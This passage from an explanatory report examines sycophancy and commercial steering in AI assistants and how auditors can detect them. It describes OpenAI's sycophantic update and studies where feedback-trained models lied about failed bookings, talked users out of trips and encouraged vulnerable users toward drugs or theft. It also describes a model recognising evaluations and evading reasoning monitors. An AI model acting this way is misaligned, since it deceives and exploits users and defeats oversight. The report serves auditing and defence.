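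OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the formula above, raising *w* likewise lowers the weight on quality.

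The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' feedback and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

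The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw a problem and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The users' approval was misleading because flattery had probably helped produce it. Investors in the fund experiment were also fairly satisfied with the chatbot that had persuaded them to choose the worse fund. In such cases, a company that asks people whether they like the assistant is partly measuring how well the assistant pleases them.

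OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, but its list of changes did not include dropping thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward.

Many ChatGPT users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) believe that companies make chatbots sycophantic on purpose to keep people engaged. Others blame the raters, the training data or users themselves. These suspicions aren't evidence of a company's motives. OpenAI describes the episode as a mistake that it reversed within days. The episode is evidence that training on satisfaction can harm users, but weaker evidence that OpenAI was steering them for profit.

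### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

Many researchers blame sycophancy on *preference training*, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between answers. Shapira and colleagues argue that if raters favour replies that agree with a user's false belief, the reward model will tend to score agreement more highly, and training will make it more common. In experiments, they found that such gaps in reward were common and changed models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before preference training.

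Later evidence suggests that preference training is often a minor cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three families of small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each copy, giving nine comparisons. Before preference training, when the models had already learned to continue text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were at least 92 percent as high as afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

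One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. In all three families, models did this most often before they were trained to imitate example answers. Yang and colleagues argue that developers who choose those examples may bear more responsibility for sycophancy than users who prefer flattery.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the problem in the comparisons themselves. They graded answers from three public collections of human preferences, distinguishing agreement that a claim deserves from agreement that it doesn't. In most comparisons, the preferred answer was as agreeable as the rejected one or the difference was small. Preferred answers were more agreeable more often than they were less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third.

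The results varied with who gave the ratings and why. Chatbot Arena is an open website where people compare models. When someone defended a mistaken moral view or misjudged a conflict with another person, voters there favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In the collection designed to capture values across five countries, raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. A company that trains on votes from its own users is probably closer to the Chatbot Arena case.

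These studies examined ordinary preference data, and none trained a model on live engagement. They don't contradict OpenAI's account of what happened when it added a new signal from users. But they show that a flattering assistant may have learned to flatter before its deployer had any influence over it, and in that case the deployer's stake can't be the cause.

The character a company wants for its assistant can matter too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect, about 3 points, when they rewarded a model for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly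 selected values had effects in both directions.

Personal information had a larger effect. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. This required no training. A brokerage's assistant given a profile of a customer who considers herself a bold investor may therefore be less likely to question a reckless trade.

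### An assistant that talked users out of booking

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the assistant admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book, or it cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

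An airline would not have wanted this behaviour, since talking customers out of a flight loses the sale. The training rewarded good feedback, and the assistant pursued it in ways that harmed both the user and the business. A reward helps the deployer only to the extent that it tracks the deployer's profit. If a brokerage rewarded completed trades, the reward would track its income much more closely, and the same process would be more likely to produce steering in the brokerage's favour.

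In another scenario, simulated users who were tempted by drugs, violence or theft turned to a chatbot for support. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when these vulnerable users made up only 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

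Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour, although it made the model look safer on standard tests. Then they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but it backfired in the booking scenario, where the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

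The main weakness of this work is that its users are simulated. Williams and colleagues call one scenario unrealistic, the one in which people follow harmful advice and then have a good experience. But they argue that training can produce steering even if only a small minority of real users behave this way. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on ratings from real people taught models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct.

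In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the scenarios with a different training method and 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In each scenario, half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, and models again learned to exploit those users. One trained model told a 23-year-old who hoped to work in fashion that she would be "a fool not to try" smoking to stay thin.

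Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy scenario but more when they gave general advice or discussed politics. The therapy prompt described the model as a therapist and the user as easily persuaded, and larger models responded to these cues with more caution. In the other scenarios, the only clue was how the user wrote, such as a tone that invited approval. Larger models were better at detecting this and used it to earn a higher reward. A brokerage's assistant would often have only this kind of clue, since customers don't say that they are easily persuaded.

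Earlier safety training offered some protection. Two models without it became about as exploitative in the therapy scenario as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as those two showed little harmful behaviour. This agrees with Shapira and colleagues' result, because Eshuijs and colleagues' method can only reinforce replies that a model already produces. But the protection was hard to judge in advance, since three models in one family behaved equally well at the start and differed widely after training.

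### Whether more use means better lives

Training on engagement would do little harm if people were better off the more they used an assistant. The best long-term evidence concerns companion apps. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had made the chatbots a larger part of their daily lives at the start tended to do so at the follow-up too. They also used them more for companionship and shared more about themselves.

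This continued use was linked to lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for how people felt at the start. People who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, which explained most of the link.

The associations were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each indirect link. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone whose friends moved away during the year might have become unhappy and turned to a chatbot. Almost two thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey. Zhang and colleagues cite several other studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness or gave people emotional support.

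*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites two further studies that bear more directly on advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed personal advice from an AI but that their well-being didn't improve. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for the benefit of others.

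The evidence is too thin to conclude that heavy use generally harms people, but it doesn't support treating engagement as a measure of welfare. Companies could gather much better evidence. Meta, for example, randomly assigned users to more and less engaging versions of its characters. If it had asked both groups how they were doing, and followed them for months instead of a week, it could have estimated whether the extra engagement benefited them.

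### The defence: people return to what helps them

A company might reply that people know what is good for them, since they keep using a tool that works and abandon one that wastes their time. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow rules written by researchers, while the reactions of real users reflect what people outside the laboratory want. Anderson and colleagues disagree with training on immediate preferences, but they acknowledge that it has made assistants pleasant and easy to use, and that an assistant trained to improve people's lives might feel intrusive or preachy.

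Meta's characters offer some support for this defence. Over the 15 versions, needless refusals in users' conversations fell from more than 20 percent to less than 5 percent. The share of replies that violated a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8. Users presumably welcomed both changes. A company would be foolish to ignore whether people come back, because an assistant can't help anyone if nobody wants to use it.

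The defence is strongest when people can quickly check the result. A programmer knows within minutes whether the code runs, and if it doesn't, she may try a competitor. The defence is much weaker for the customer with the index fund, who may not learn for 20 years whether she should have kept it, and will never see how the alternative would have turned out.

Returning can also mean that the assistant hasn't helped. A customer who learns that she can leave her savings alone may have no questions for months, while one who comes away with a vague worry about the market may be back the next morning. A reward for returning would favour the conversation that left the customer worried. To tell whether a return was a good sign, the brokerage would need to know why the customer came back.

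### Rewards that look further ahead

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. They would keep the usual training for tasks such as coding and summaries, where people can judge an answer at once. Their example is someone who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable thing to say once. After weeks of it, the person may have put off looking honestly at the situation, and that problem wouldn't show up in ratings of single replies.

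They describe three kinds of signal, from cheapest to most expensive. A company could score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it offers comfort without endorsing a doubtful claim. It could train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Or it could contact people days or weeks later and prefer the conversations that led to less regret or more progress towards their goals.

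The obvious objections are that follow-up answers are sparse and unreliable, and that collecting them could become surveillance. Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-ups should be voluntary and ask for as little as possible. They also point out that engagement affects people's lives too, and that companies already optimise for it without checking the results. They respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that users should choose the mode, get a short reason whenever the assistant disagrees with them, and be able to overrule it. But people who mainly want reassurance may be the least likely to choose a mode that challenges them.

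A brokerage would have trouble using customers' regret as a signal, because how they felt about a fund after a year would depend partly on market luck. It would get a fairer signal by asking whether they had understood the costs and risks, and whether the fund still suited the purpose they had described.

A longer horizon doesn't by itself make a signal safe. Williams and colleagues note that some researchers expect manipulation to get worse when models learn to plan for distant rewards. When Williams and colleagues tried to train over as many as ten steps, training was too unstable to test this. Retention is also a long-term signal, and Han and colleagues list it among those Meta might explore next. If a brokerage rewarded its assistant for customers who were still trading a year later, the assistant could earn that reward by making trading a habit.

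## How can steering be detected?

A brokerage that rewards its assistant when customers come back may not know whether the assistant has begun to steer them, and the customers know even less. Detecting steering requires comparing the assistant's actual reply with the one it would have given if the deployer had no stake. A *matched-pair audit* makes this comparison by sending an assistant requests that are identical except for the deployer's stake.

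### A matched-pair audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor can edit the system prompt of the brokerage's assistant. A customer asks which of two index funds to buy, and one of them pays the brokerage.

1. **Hold the request fixed.** Every conversation uses the same question, customer profile, fund data and model version, and starts afresh so that nothing carries over from the last one.
2. **Vary only the stake.** Half of the conversations use the brokerage's real prompt, with its line about featured funds. The other half use the prompt the brokerage would have written if both funds paid it the same.
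3. **Randomise the sponsor.** A coin toss decides which fund pays. If one fund is simply better, it will be the sponsor only half the time, so its quality can't explain the result. In the no-stake half, the coin toss marks a fund on paper only.
4. **Repeat.** A model can answer the same question differently each time. Running the two versions in random order also prevents an unannounced software update from affecting only one of them.
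5. **Score the replies blind.** Whoever records which fund the assistant recommended shouldn't know which prompt produced the reply.
6. **Compare.** The estimate of steering is the rate at which the assistant recommends the marked fund with the stake, minus the rate without it.

In the second step, the auditor should compare the assistant's behavior with and without a stake, rather than under large and small stakes. *Just Ask for a Table* varied the commission in the flight-booking experiment from 1 to 20 percent, which changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. An auditor who ran only this test might have cleared the model, even though it recommended the sponsored flight 61 percent of the time in the main experiment.

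The auditor also needs to know how much the replies vary when nothing has changed. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of advertising in the online tools that AI agents consult, sent each tool the same query more than once and measured how much the ads differed. A difference in ads between queries on different topics counted as an effect of the topic only if it was larger than the difference between identical queries.

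They used a *permutation test* to check whether chance could explain the difference. For the brokerage, the auditor would randomly swap the labels "stake" and "no stake" within each pair of replies, recalculate the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. If random labels almost never produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

McNemar's test, a simpler test for yes-or-no outcomes, ignores every pair in which both replies made the same recommendation. If the change to the prompt made no difference, the remaining pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. *Just Ask for a Table* applied the test to 1,000 pairs of flight requests, in which one request of each pair asked for a table. In 465 pairs, the model recommended the sponsored flight only when the customer didn't ask for a table. The reverse happened in 6 pairs.

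### How many conversations an audit needs

Suppose the assistant recommends the marked fund 50 percent of the time without the stake and 60 percent of the time with it. A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed in each half, or *arm*, of the audit:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no steering, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a difference of this size at 80 percent. The result is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 conversations per arm. Halving the difference to 5 points roughly quadruples this to about 1,560.

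By the same formula, the 100 trials per condition that Wu and colleagues ran can reliably detect a difference of about 19 percentage points from a baseline of 50 percent. That was more than enough for models that heavily favoured the sponsor, but an audit of that size would usually miss a 5-point tilt, which could still be worth a lot of money to a brokerage with a million customers.

Averages can also hide severe steering of a few people. In the last section, a model learned to exploit the 2 percent of simulated users who were vulnerable. Suppose 2 percent of the brokerage's customers are anxious beginners, and the stake makes the assistant recommend the sponsored fund to them every time instead of half the time, while it treats everyone else fairly. The overall rate then rises only from 50 to 51 percent, and the auditor would need about 39,000 conversations per arm to detect the increase.

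If the auditor tests anxious beginners separately, 12 conversations per arm are enough. (This figure comes from an exact calculation, because the formula is unreliable for such small numbers.) But the auditor doesn't know which types of customer to test, and each additional type brings another chance of a false alarm. With 50 types and a 5 percent risk for each, about two or three will look suspicious by chance. A stricter threshold of 0.1 percent per type solves this but raises the requirement to 24 conversations per arm. Testing all 50 types would then take 2,400 conversations, compared with about 78,000 for the undivided audit.

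Comparing how the assistant treats different groups of customers can reveal that it steers anxious beginners only if they are one of the groups compared. An auditor who divides customers by age and income might never notice that the assistant responds to nervous phrasing.

Recommending different things to different types of customer isn't enough to show steering either. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) describes 325,000 tests of 13 models by researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average to wealthy profiles than to low-income ones. That gap might reflect an assumption that rich travellers want more comfort, and have nothing to do with commissions. To attribute it to the deployer's financial interest, an auditor would have to show that the gap widens when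 the deployer profits from it.

### What each observer can see

| Observer | What they can see | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own conversations | Whether a reply looks odd |
| Outside auditor | Replies to many test accounts, and any ads shown with them | Whether replies differ by type of user, subscription, country or date |
| Deployer | System prompt, contracts, logs and results of A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen customers | Whether removing the stake changes the replies, and what customers do next |
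| Model developer | Training data, reward models and their weights | Whether training rewarded engagement, and how strongly |

A company that trains its own model, such as OpenAI, is in both of the last two rows. A brokerage that rents its model can read every conversation and still not know what the developer rewarded during training.

Users are in the weakest position to detect steering. Most people in the book experiment noticed no bias, and a user who sees only one conversation has nothing to compare it with. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't audit answers for subtle favouritism without access to training data or fine-tuning. Users do need that access to find the cause, but a group of them could discover that an assistant favours a product by pooling their conversations.

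Only the company's records can show how much weight it gave to engagement, whether it released a new version because an A/B test showed that customers traded more with it, and what happened to customers' savings afterwards. Outsiders seldom get these records. According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), legal limits and uncooperative platforms confine most real-world audits to *black-box* access, in which researchers see only a system's inputs and outputs. Researchers also struggle to build a representative sample of users.

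### Finding a no-stake comparison from outside

An outsider can't rewrite the brokerage's prompt, but may find a situation in which the stake is smaller or absent.

An auditor could first compare versions of the same product. For example, they could ask ChatGPT the same questions on a free account and on an ad-free paid plan, and see whether advertisers' products come up more often on the free account. But subscribers may also get a different model, which could itself change the recommendations. Comparing free accounts with ads turned on and off would better isolate the effect of ads.

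An auditor could also compare answers from before and after ads arrive in a country. After the American launch, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An auditor who had recorded answers in Canada before ads arrived there could check whether they changed more than answers did over the same weeks in a country still without ads. This would reveal steering that depends on whether ads run in a country. It would miss steering trained into a model that OpenAI uses everywhere, because the answers would change in both countries at once.

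If a company builds its assistant on a rented model, an auditor can rent the same model, give it a neutral prompt, and compare the answers. Suppose the model with the neutral prompt advises customers to keep their index fund, while a brokerage's assistant advises them to switch. The brokerage's additions are the likely cause. Those additions may include legitimate rules, such as a ban on discussing products the brokerage doesn't sell, so the auditor would still have to work out which addition changed the advice.

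An auditor can also give the deployer a financial stake by becoming an advertiser. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) recounts that the news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT to study how OpenAI targets them. Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers. They need more than 25,000 entries to target the people on a list, but can use a shorter list to exclude people. An auditor could therefore exclude a random half of its own test accounts from a campaign and ask all of them for a recommendation. If ChatGPT named the advertised product more often to the accounts that remained eligible, the campaign would have influenced the answers. But a few thousand dollars of advertising is a trivial stake for OpenAI, so finding no difference would be weak evidence about the influence of its largest advertisers.

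### Judges that miscount

Audits can include thousands of conversations, too many for people to read, so researchers usually have another model score the replies. In *Just Ask for a Table*, three such judges scored the same 1,000 replies from the flight-booking test. GPT-4o found sponsored recommendations in 47 percent of them, gpt-oss-120b in 65 percent and GPT-4o mini in 71 percent.

The judges agreed well on whether a reply had brought up the sponsored flight. They agreed much less on whether the assistant had concealed the sponsorship, which requires interpretation. The two GPT-4o models put the concealment rate at about a third, and gpt-oss-120b put it at 5 percent.

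Ordinary programming decisions caused even larger errors. The first version of the software limited judges' output to 64 tokens. One judge used them all on reasoning and never reached a verdict, so the software recorded its answers as "unclear" and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, when the original study implied about 65 percent. In another case, the judge could read the assistant's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. The judge mistook this for disclosure to the customer, so the measured concealment rate was 3 percent, compared with roughly 96 percent in the original study.

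A comparison between two arms can still be useful with an inaccurate judge if the judge makes the same mistakes in both. Suppose a judge recognises 90 percent of sponsored recommendations and wrongly flags 10 percent of other replies. If the true rate of sponsored recommendations rises from 50 to 60 percent, the measured rate will rise from 50 to 58 percent. The auditor will underestimate the steering and need about 605 conversations per arm instead of 385 to detect it, but the judge's errors won't create the appearance of steering where there is none. Likewise, in the flight tests, asking for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations according to all three judges.

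The comparison can mislead if the judge makes more errors in one arm than in the other. For example, a judge that can see the word "sponsored" in one of the two prompts may read the reply to that prompt more suspiciously. The auditor should show the judge only the text the customer would see, and have people check a random sample from each arm.

Some audits also use a model to write the test conversations. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the results of these audits can depend on the background material the auditing model receives. More material didn't always make the scenarios more realistic. When Grok tested a DeepSeek model for compliance with harmful requests, judges rated the scenarios 7.82 for realism without extra material and 7.40 when Grok had a real codebase to work from.

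### Why covert ads are hard to classify

A *classifier* for covert advertising estimates whether a single reply contains a hidden ad, without a second arm for comparison. Users could run one in their browser, and regulators could use one to scan large numbers of conversations.

*Commercialized Generative AI* (2023) found that GPT-4 and the search assistant YouChat could easily blend ads into answers with only basic instructions, and named detection as a next step. *AdSteer* (2026), a study of ads written into models' answers, has an evaluator grade each brand mention by how much it disrupts the conversation. The best grade is "seamless", and seamless mentions are also the hardest for a classifier to detect.

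Simple word lists produce predictable false matches. In *Ads for Agents*, "ad" matched the software product Active Directory, "commission" matched the European Commission, and "sponsor" matched clinical trials. The researchers had to remove these matches by hand.

More sophisticated classifiers can recognise a promotional tone, but a sentence in that tone isn't always an ad. "This fund has low charges and a long record" could be honest advice or paid promotion. *Ads for Agents* therefore counted an item as an ad only if there was evidence of a paid relationship, such as a label, an affiliate code in the link or a statement in the documentation. A brokerage assistant's reply may contain none of these, and if the assistant steers by leaving a fund out, the classifier has no sentence to flag.

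When covert ads are rare, most of a classifier's warnings can be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies contain a covert ad, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the other replies. It will flag 90 replies with ads and 495 without, so only about 15 percent of its warnings will be right. That might be good enough for choosing conversations to inspect more closely, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a company.

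Ads can also enter through tools the assistant consults. Few of the more than 100,000 servers in *Ads for Agents* carried ads, and most that did inserted their own affiliate links or redirects. The researchers looked for five kinds of disclosure, including a sponsored label and the advertiser's identity. No ad had all five, and only four ads had four of them. A brokerage whose assistant relied on such a tool to compare funds could pass on paid recommendations without knowing it.

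### Audits of the ads people receive

Auditors of real advertising usually build *sock puppets*, simulated accounts that differ in one respect, and record which ads each receives. The technique predates chatbots. *Ads for Agents* cites AdFisher, an automated tool used in experiments in which female profiles received fewer ads for high-paying jobs.

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, studied ads in ChatGPT using 91 accounts that represented people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic make-up. The researchers used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The analysis covers ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa presented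 it to a policy audience in October in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds of an ad fell by about 2 percent for each additional $1,000 of median household income, or about 18 percent for an extra $10,000. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

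The researchers couldn't tell why income mattered. Advertisers may have aimed at poorer areas, or the simulated conversations may have differed in some way that attracted ads. The ad delivery system could also have produced the pattern by itself. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok, cites earlier studies in which automatic optimisation sent ads to a very different audience from the one the advertiser intended.

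ChatGPT's ads were separate from its answers, so the audit measured who sees advertising but not whether advertising changes the advice. An assistant could show poorer people more ads and still give everyone the same answer.

A commercial study came closer to answering the second question. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) analysed 50,006 shopping-related prompts for SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, and found ads on 25.94 percent of them. Lurie and colleagues collected fewer than 3 ads per 100 conversations, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of prompts and the date of the test. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's answer also cited the advertiser in 3.63 percent of the ad placements, compared with 11.53 percent in Google's AI Mode.

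Neither percentage measures how often steering occurs. A company that sells running shoes will advertise beside questions about running shoes, and a good answer may well mention that company. To interpret the overlap, we would need to know how often the answers cite the same company when it isn't advertising.

### Checks while the assistant is in development

Deployers and developers can look for warning signs before and after each release without waiting for an outside audit. Some of these signs are visible only to insiders.

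During training, a developer can compare the reward model's scores with ratings from people whose judgements weren't used to train it. The brokerage could ask independent financial planners to rate a sample of replies from each new version. If the reward keeps rising while the planners' ratings level off or fall, the assistant is earning more reward without giving better advice. Meta's warning threshold for win rates works on a similar principle.

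After release, the brokerage can keep a *long-term holdout*, a small random group of customers whose assistant was never trained on engagement. Comparing them with other customers for a week would show whether the newer assistant increases trading, and continuing for a year could also show whether customers who used it paid more in fees, held riskier funds than they had planned, or closed their accounts. The holdout group's assistant has to keep receiving the other improvements, or the comparison will mix the effect of engagement training with the effect of an older model.

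Asking customers about their satisfaction again later is cheaper. A customer may give a friendly reply a thumbs-up, then think less of it three months later when she sees the charges. The brokerage should ask the holdout group the same questions, since market luck can also affect satisfaction. It should also be wary of low response rates, because customers who left in annoyance are unlikely to fill in a survey.

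The brokerage could also tell customers what it earned from their choice and let them reverse it for free, much as the book experiment did. A second group should get the same chance to switch without being told about the payment, because some people change their minds whenever they are asked. The number of extra customers who switch in the first group would be the number who object to the brokerage's stake. This check directly addresses the third question of the test, which outside audits of replies leave unanswered.

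A company also has to decide in advance which results would stop a release. OpenAI had no such rule for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that an assistant treats an auditor's made-up customer like a real one. That assumption is getting weaker. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). These findings come from general safety tests and don't show that the model hides commercial bias.

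A matched-pair audit partly controls for the model detecting that it is being tested, because any stilted question appears in both versions of the conversation. But the line about the sponsor appears in only one. If the model treats that line as a sign that its honesty is being tested, it may behave better in the conversations where the auditor is looking for bias, and the audit will understate the steering.

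Auditors can make tests harder for the model to recognize by using real customers' questions, with names removed, and sending them through the live product among ordinary traffic. They can also have judges rate each conversation for signs that the model recognized a possible test, as *Audit tools of the trade* did, and check whether conversations with those signs show less steering than the rest. This check would still miss a model that recognized the test without showing it in its output. A finding of no steering therefore deserves less confidence than a finding of steering, because a model that changed its behavior during a test would probably steer less than usual, not more.

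### What a positive result proves

Suppose the brokerage's assistant recommends the marked fund in 60 percent of 385 conversations with the stake and 50 percent of 385 without it. The auditor can conclude that the stake probably changed the assistant's recommendations, but only for the customers and model version tested. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) swapped retailers' names in otherwise identical ads and interpreted the matched pairs in the same limited way, as evidence that the output is sensitive to the changed attribute.

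The result doesn't show which conversations the stake affected. Half of the customers would have heard the same recommendation anyway, so no single customer can use the audit to prove that the brokerage steered her. The result also doesn't show whether anyone lost money, which depends on how the two funds compare.

The audit also doesn't prove intent. A manager may have written the prompt's line about featured funds to increase sales, or copied it from a template without thinking. The model may also have given the line more weight than anyone expected. An investigator would need emails, earlier drafts of the prompt and internal test results to tell which of these happened. But once the brokerage has seen the audit, it can no longer say it didn't know. If it then leaves the line in place for another year, that decision is much better evidence of its intent than anything in the assistant's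 replies.

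## Which remedies protect users?

An audit can show a brokerage that its assistant favours funds that pay the firm, but the bias will continue until someone acts. The cheapest remedy is to tell customers about the payments.

### Telling customers about the conflict

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) found that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest in business, government, the media and universities includes disclosure. Some policies require nothing else. Disclosure bans no product and leaves the decision to the customer, so few people object to it. If everyone is rational, it should also work, because customers who know about a payment can discount the advice, and advisers who want people to listen have a reason to avoid the payment.

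*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) cast doubt on disclosure as a remedy. In its experiment, participants guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had better information about the jar. Some advisers earned whatever their participant earned. Others earned money only if their participant guessed too high, and in one version they had to disclose this in a handwritten note. Advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed the conflict, and participants didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

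Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser who hasn't disclosed a conflict of interest suggests $24, and the partner guesses $23. An adviser who has disclosed it suggests $28, and the partner, now suspicious, takes off $3 and guesses $25. These figures are invented, but in the experiment, too, disclosure left advisers with more money and the people they advised with less.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports the same result with house prices and looks for the causes. One is *strategic exaggeration*, in which advisers expect people to discount their advice, so they exaggerate to compensate. A smaller group of advisers toned their advice down to keep it believable. The other is *moral licensing*. Participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone who had received a warning.

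Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. In other experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice that offered different prizes. About 92 percent of people in a pilot test preferred die A, which was worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers would get a prize only if the chooser picked die B. When these advisers recommended B, 52 percent of choosers took the bad advice if the adviser didn't disclose this interest, and 81 percent did if the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but they didn't want to deny the adviser a prize or seem to accuse the adviser of corruption. They resisted better when an outside source told them about the conflict secretly, when they could choose in private, and when they had time to think.

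Researchers still disagree about how often disclosure backfires. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that laboratory experiments in which disclosure helped often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used jars of coins but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition can only discipline advisers whose clients find out that the advice was bad.

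In the chatbot experiments on books and funds, disclosure had no clear effect in either direction. A customer alone with a chatbot probably worries less about giving offence than someone facing a human adviser, which could explain why disclosure didn't increase compliance. But those experiments couldn't have detected moral licensing, because the researchers fixed the chatbot's instructions. In a real company, a manager who has added "We may receive payments from fund providers" to the screen may feel freer to approve a pushier system prompt.

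Disclosure helped most in an experiment where people got advice from two advisers, only one of whom had a conflict of interest. Loewenstein and colleagues report that even then it worked only if both pieces of advice arrived together, each was accurately labeled, and the conflicted one was obviously biased. A brokerage could imitate this by showing its assistant's answer beside one from a model given no information about the payments. But a brokerage willing to do that might as well give customers only the unbiased answer.

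Customers have a right to know about the payments whether or not knowing protects them. But a company or regulator might mistake the notice for a solution and leave the conflict of interest in place.

### Keeping the selling away from the advice

Instead of warning customers about the payments, a deployer could prevent the payments from reaching the advice. For the brokerage, a strict separation would work like this:

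1. The assistant receives the customer's question and the facts about every fund, but nothing about who pays the brokerage.
2. It writes its answer.
3. A separate system picks an advertisement and displays it outside the answer.
4. The text of the advertisement never enters the conversation that the assistant reads, and sales figures never enter its training.

The advertising system may read the conversation, but its output must not reach the assistant. In the study of drug advertisements, an ad in the prompt was enough to change some models' recommendations.

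Separating conflicting roles has a precedent. After the collapse of Enron, whose accountants also sold it lucrative consulting services, American regulators separated auditing from consulting at accounting firms. The book experiment also indirectly supports separation, since sponsored books gained little when the chatbot only listed them first and described them neutrally.

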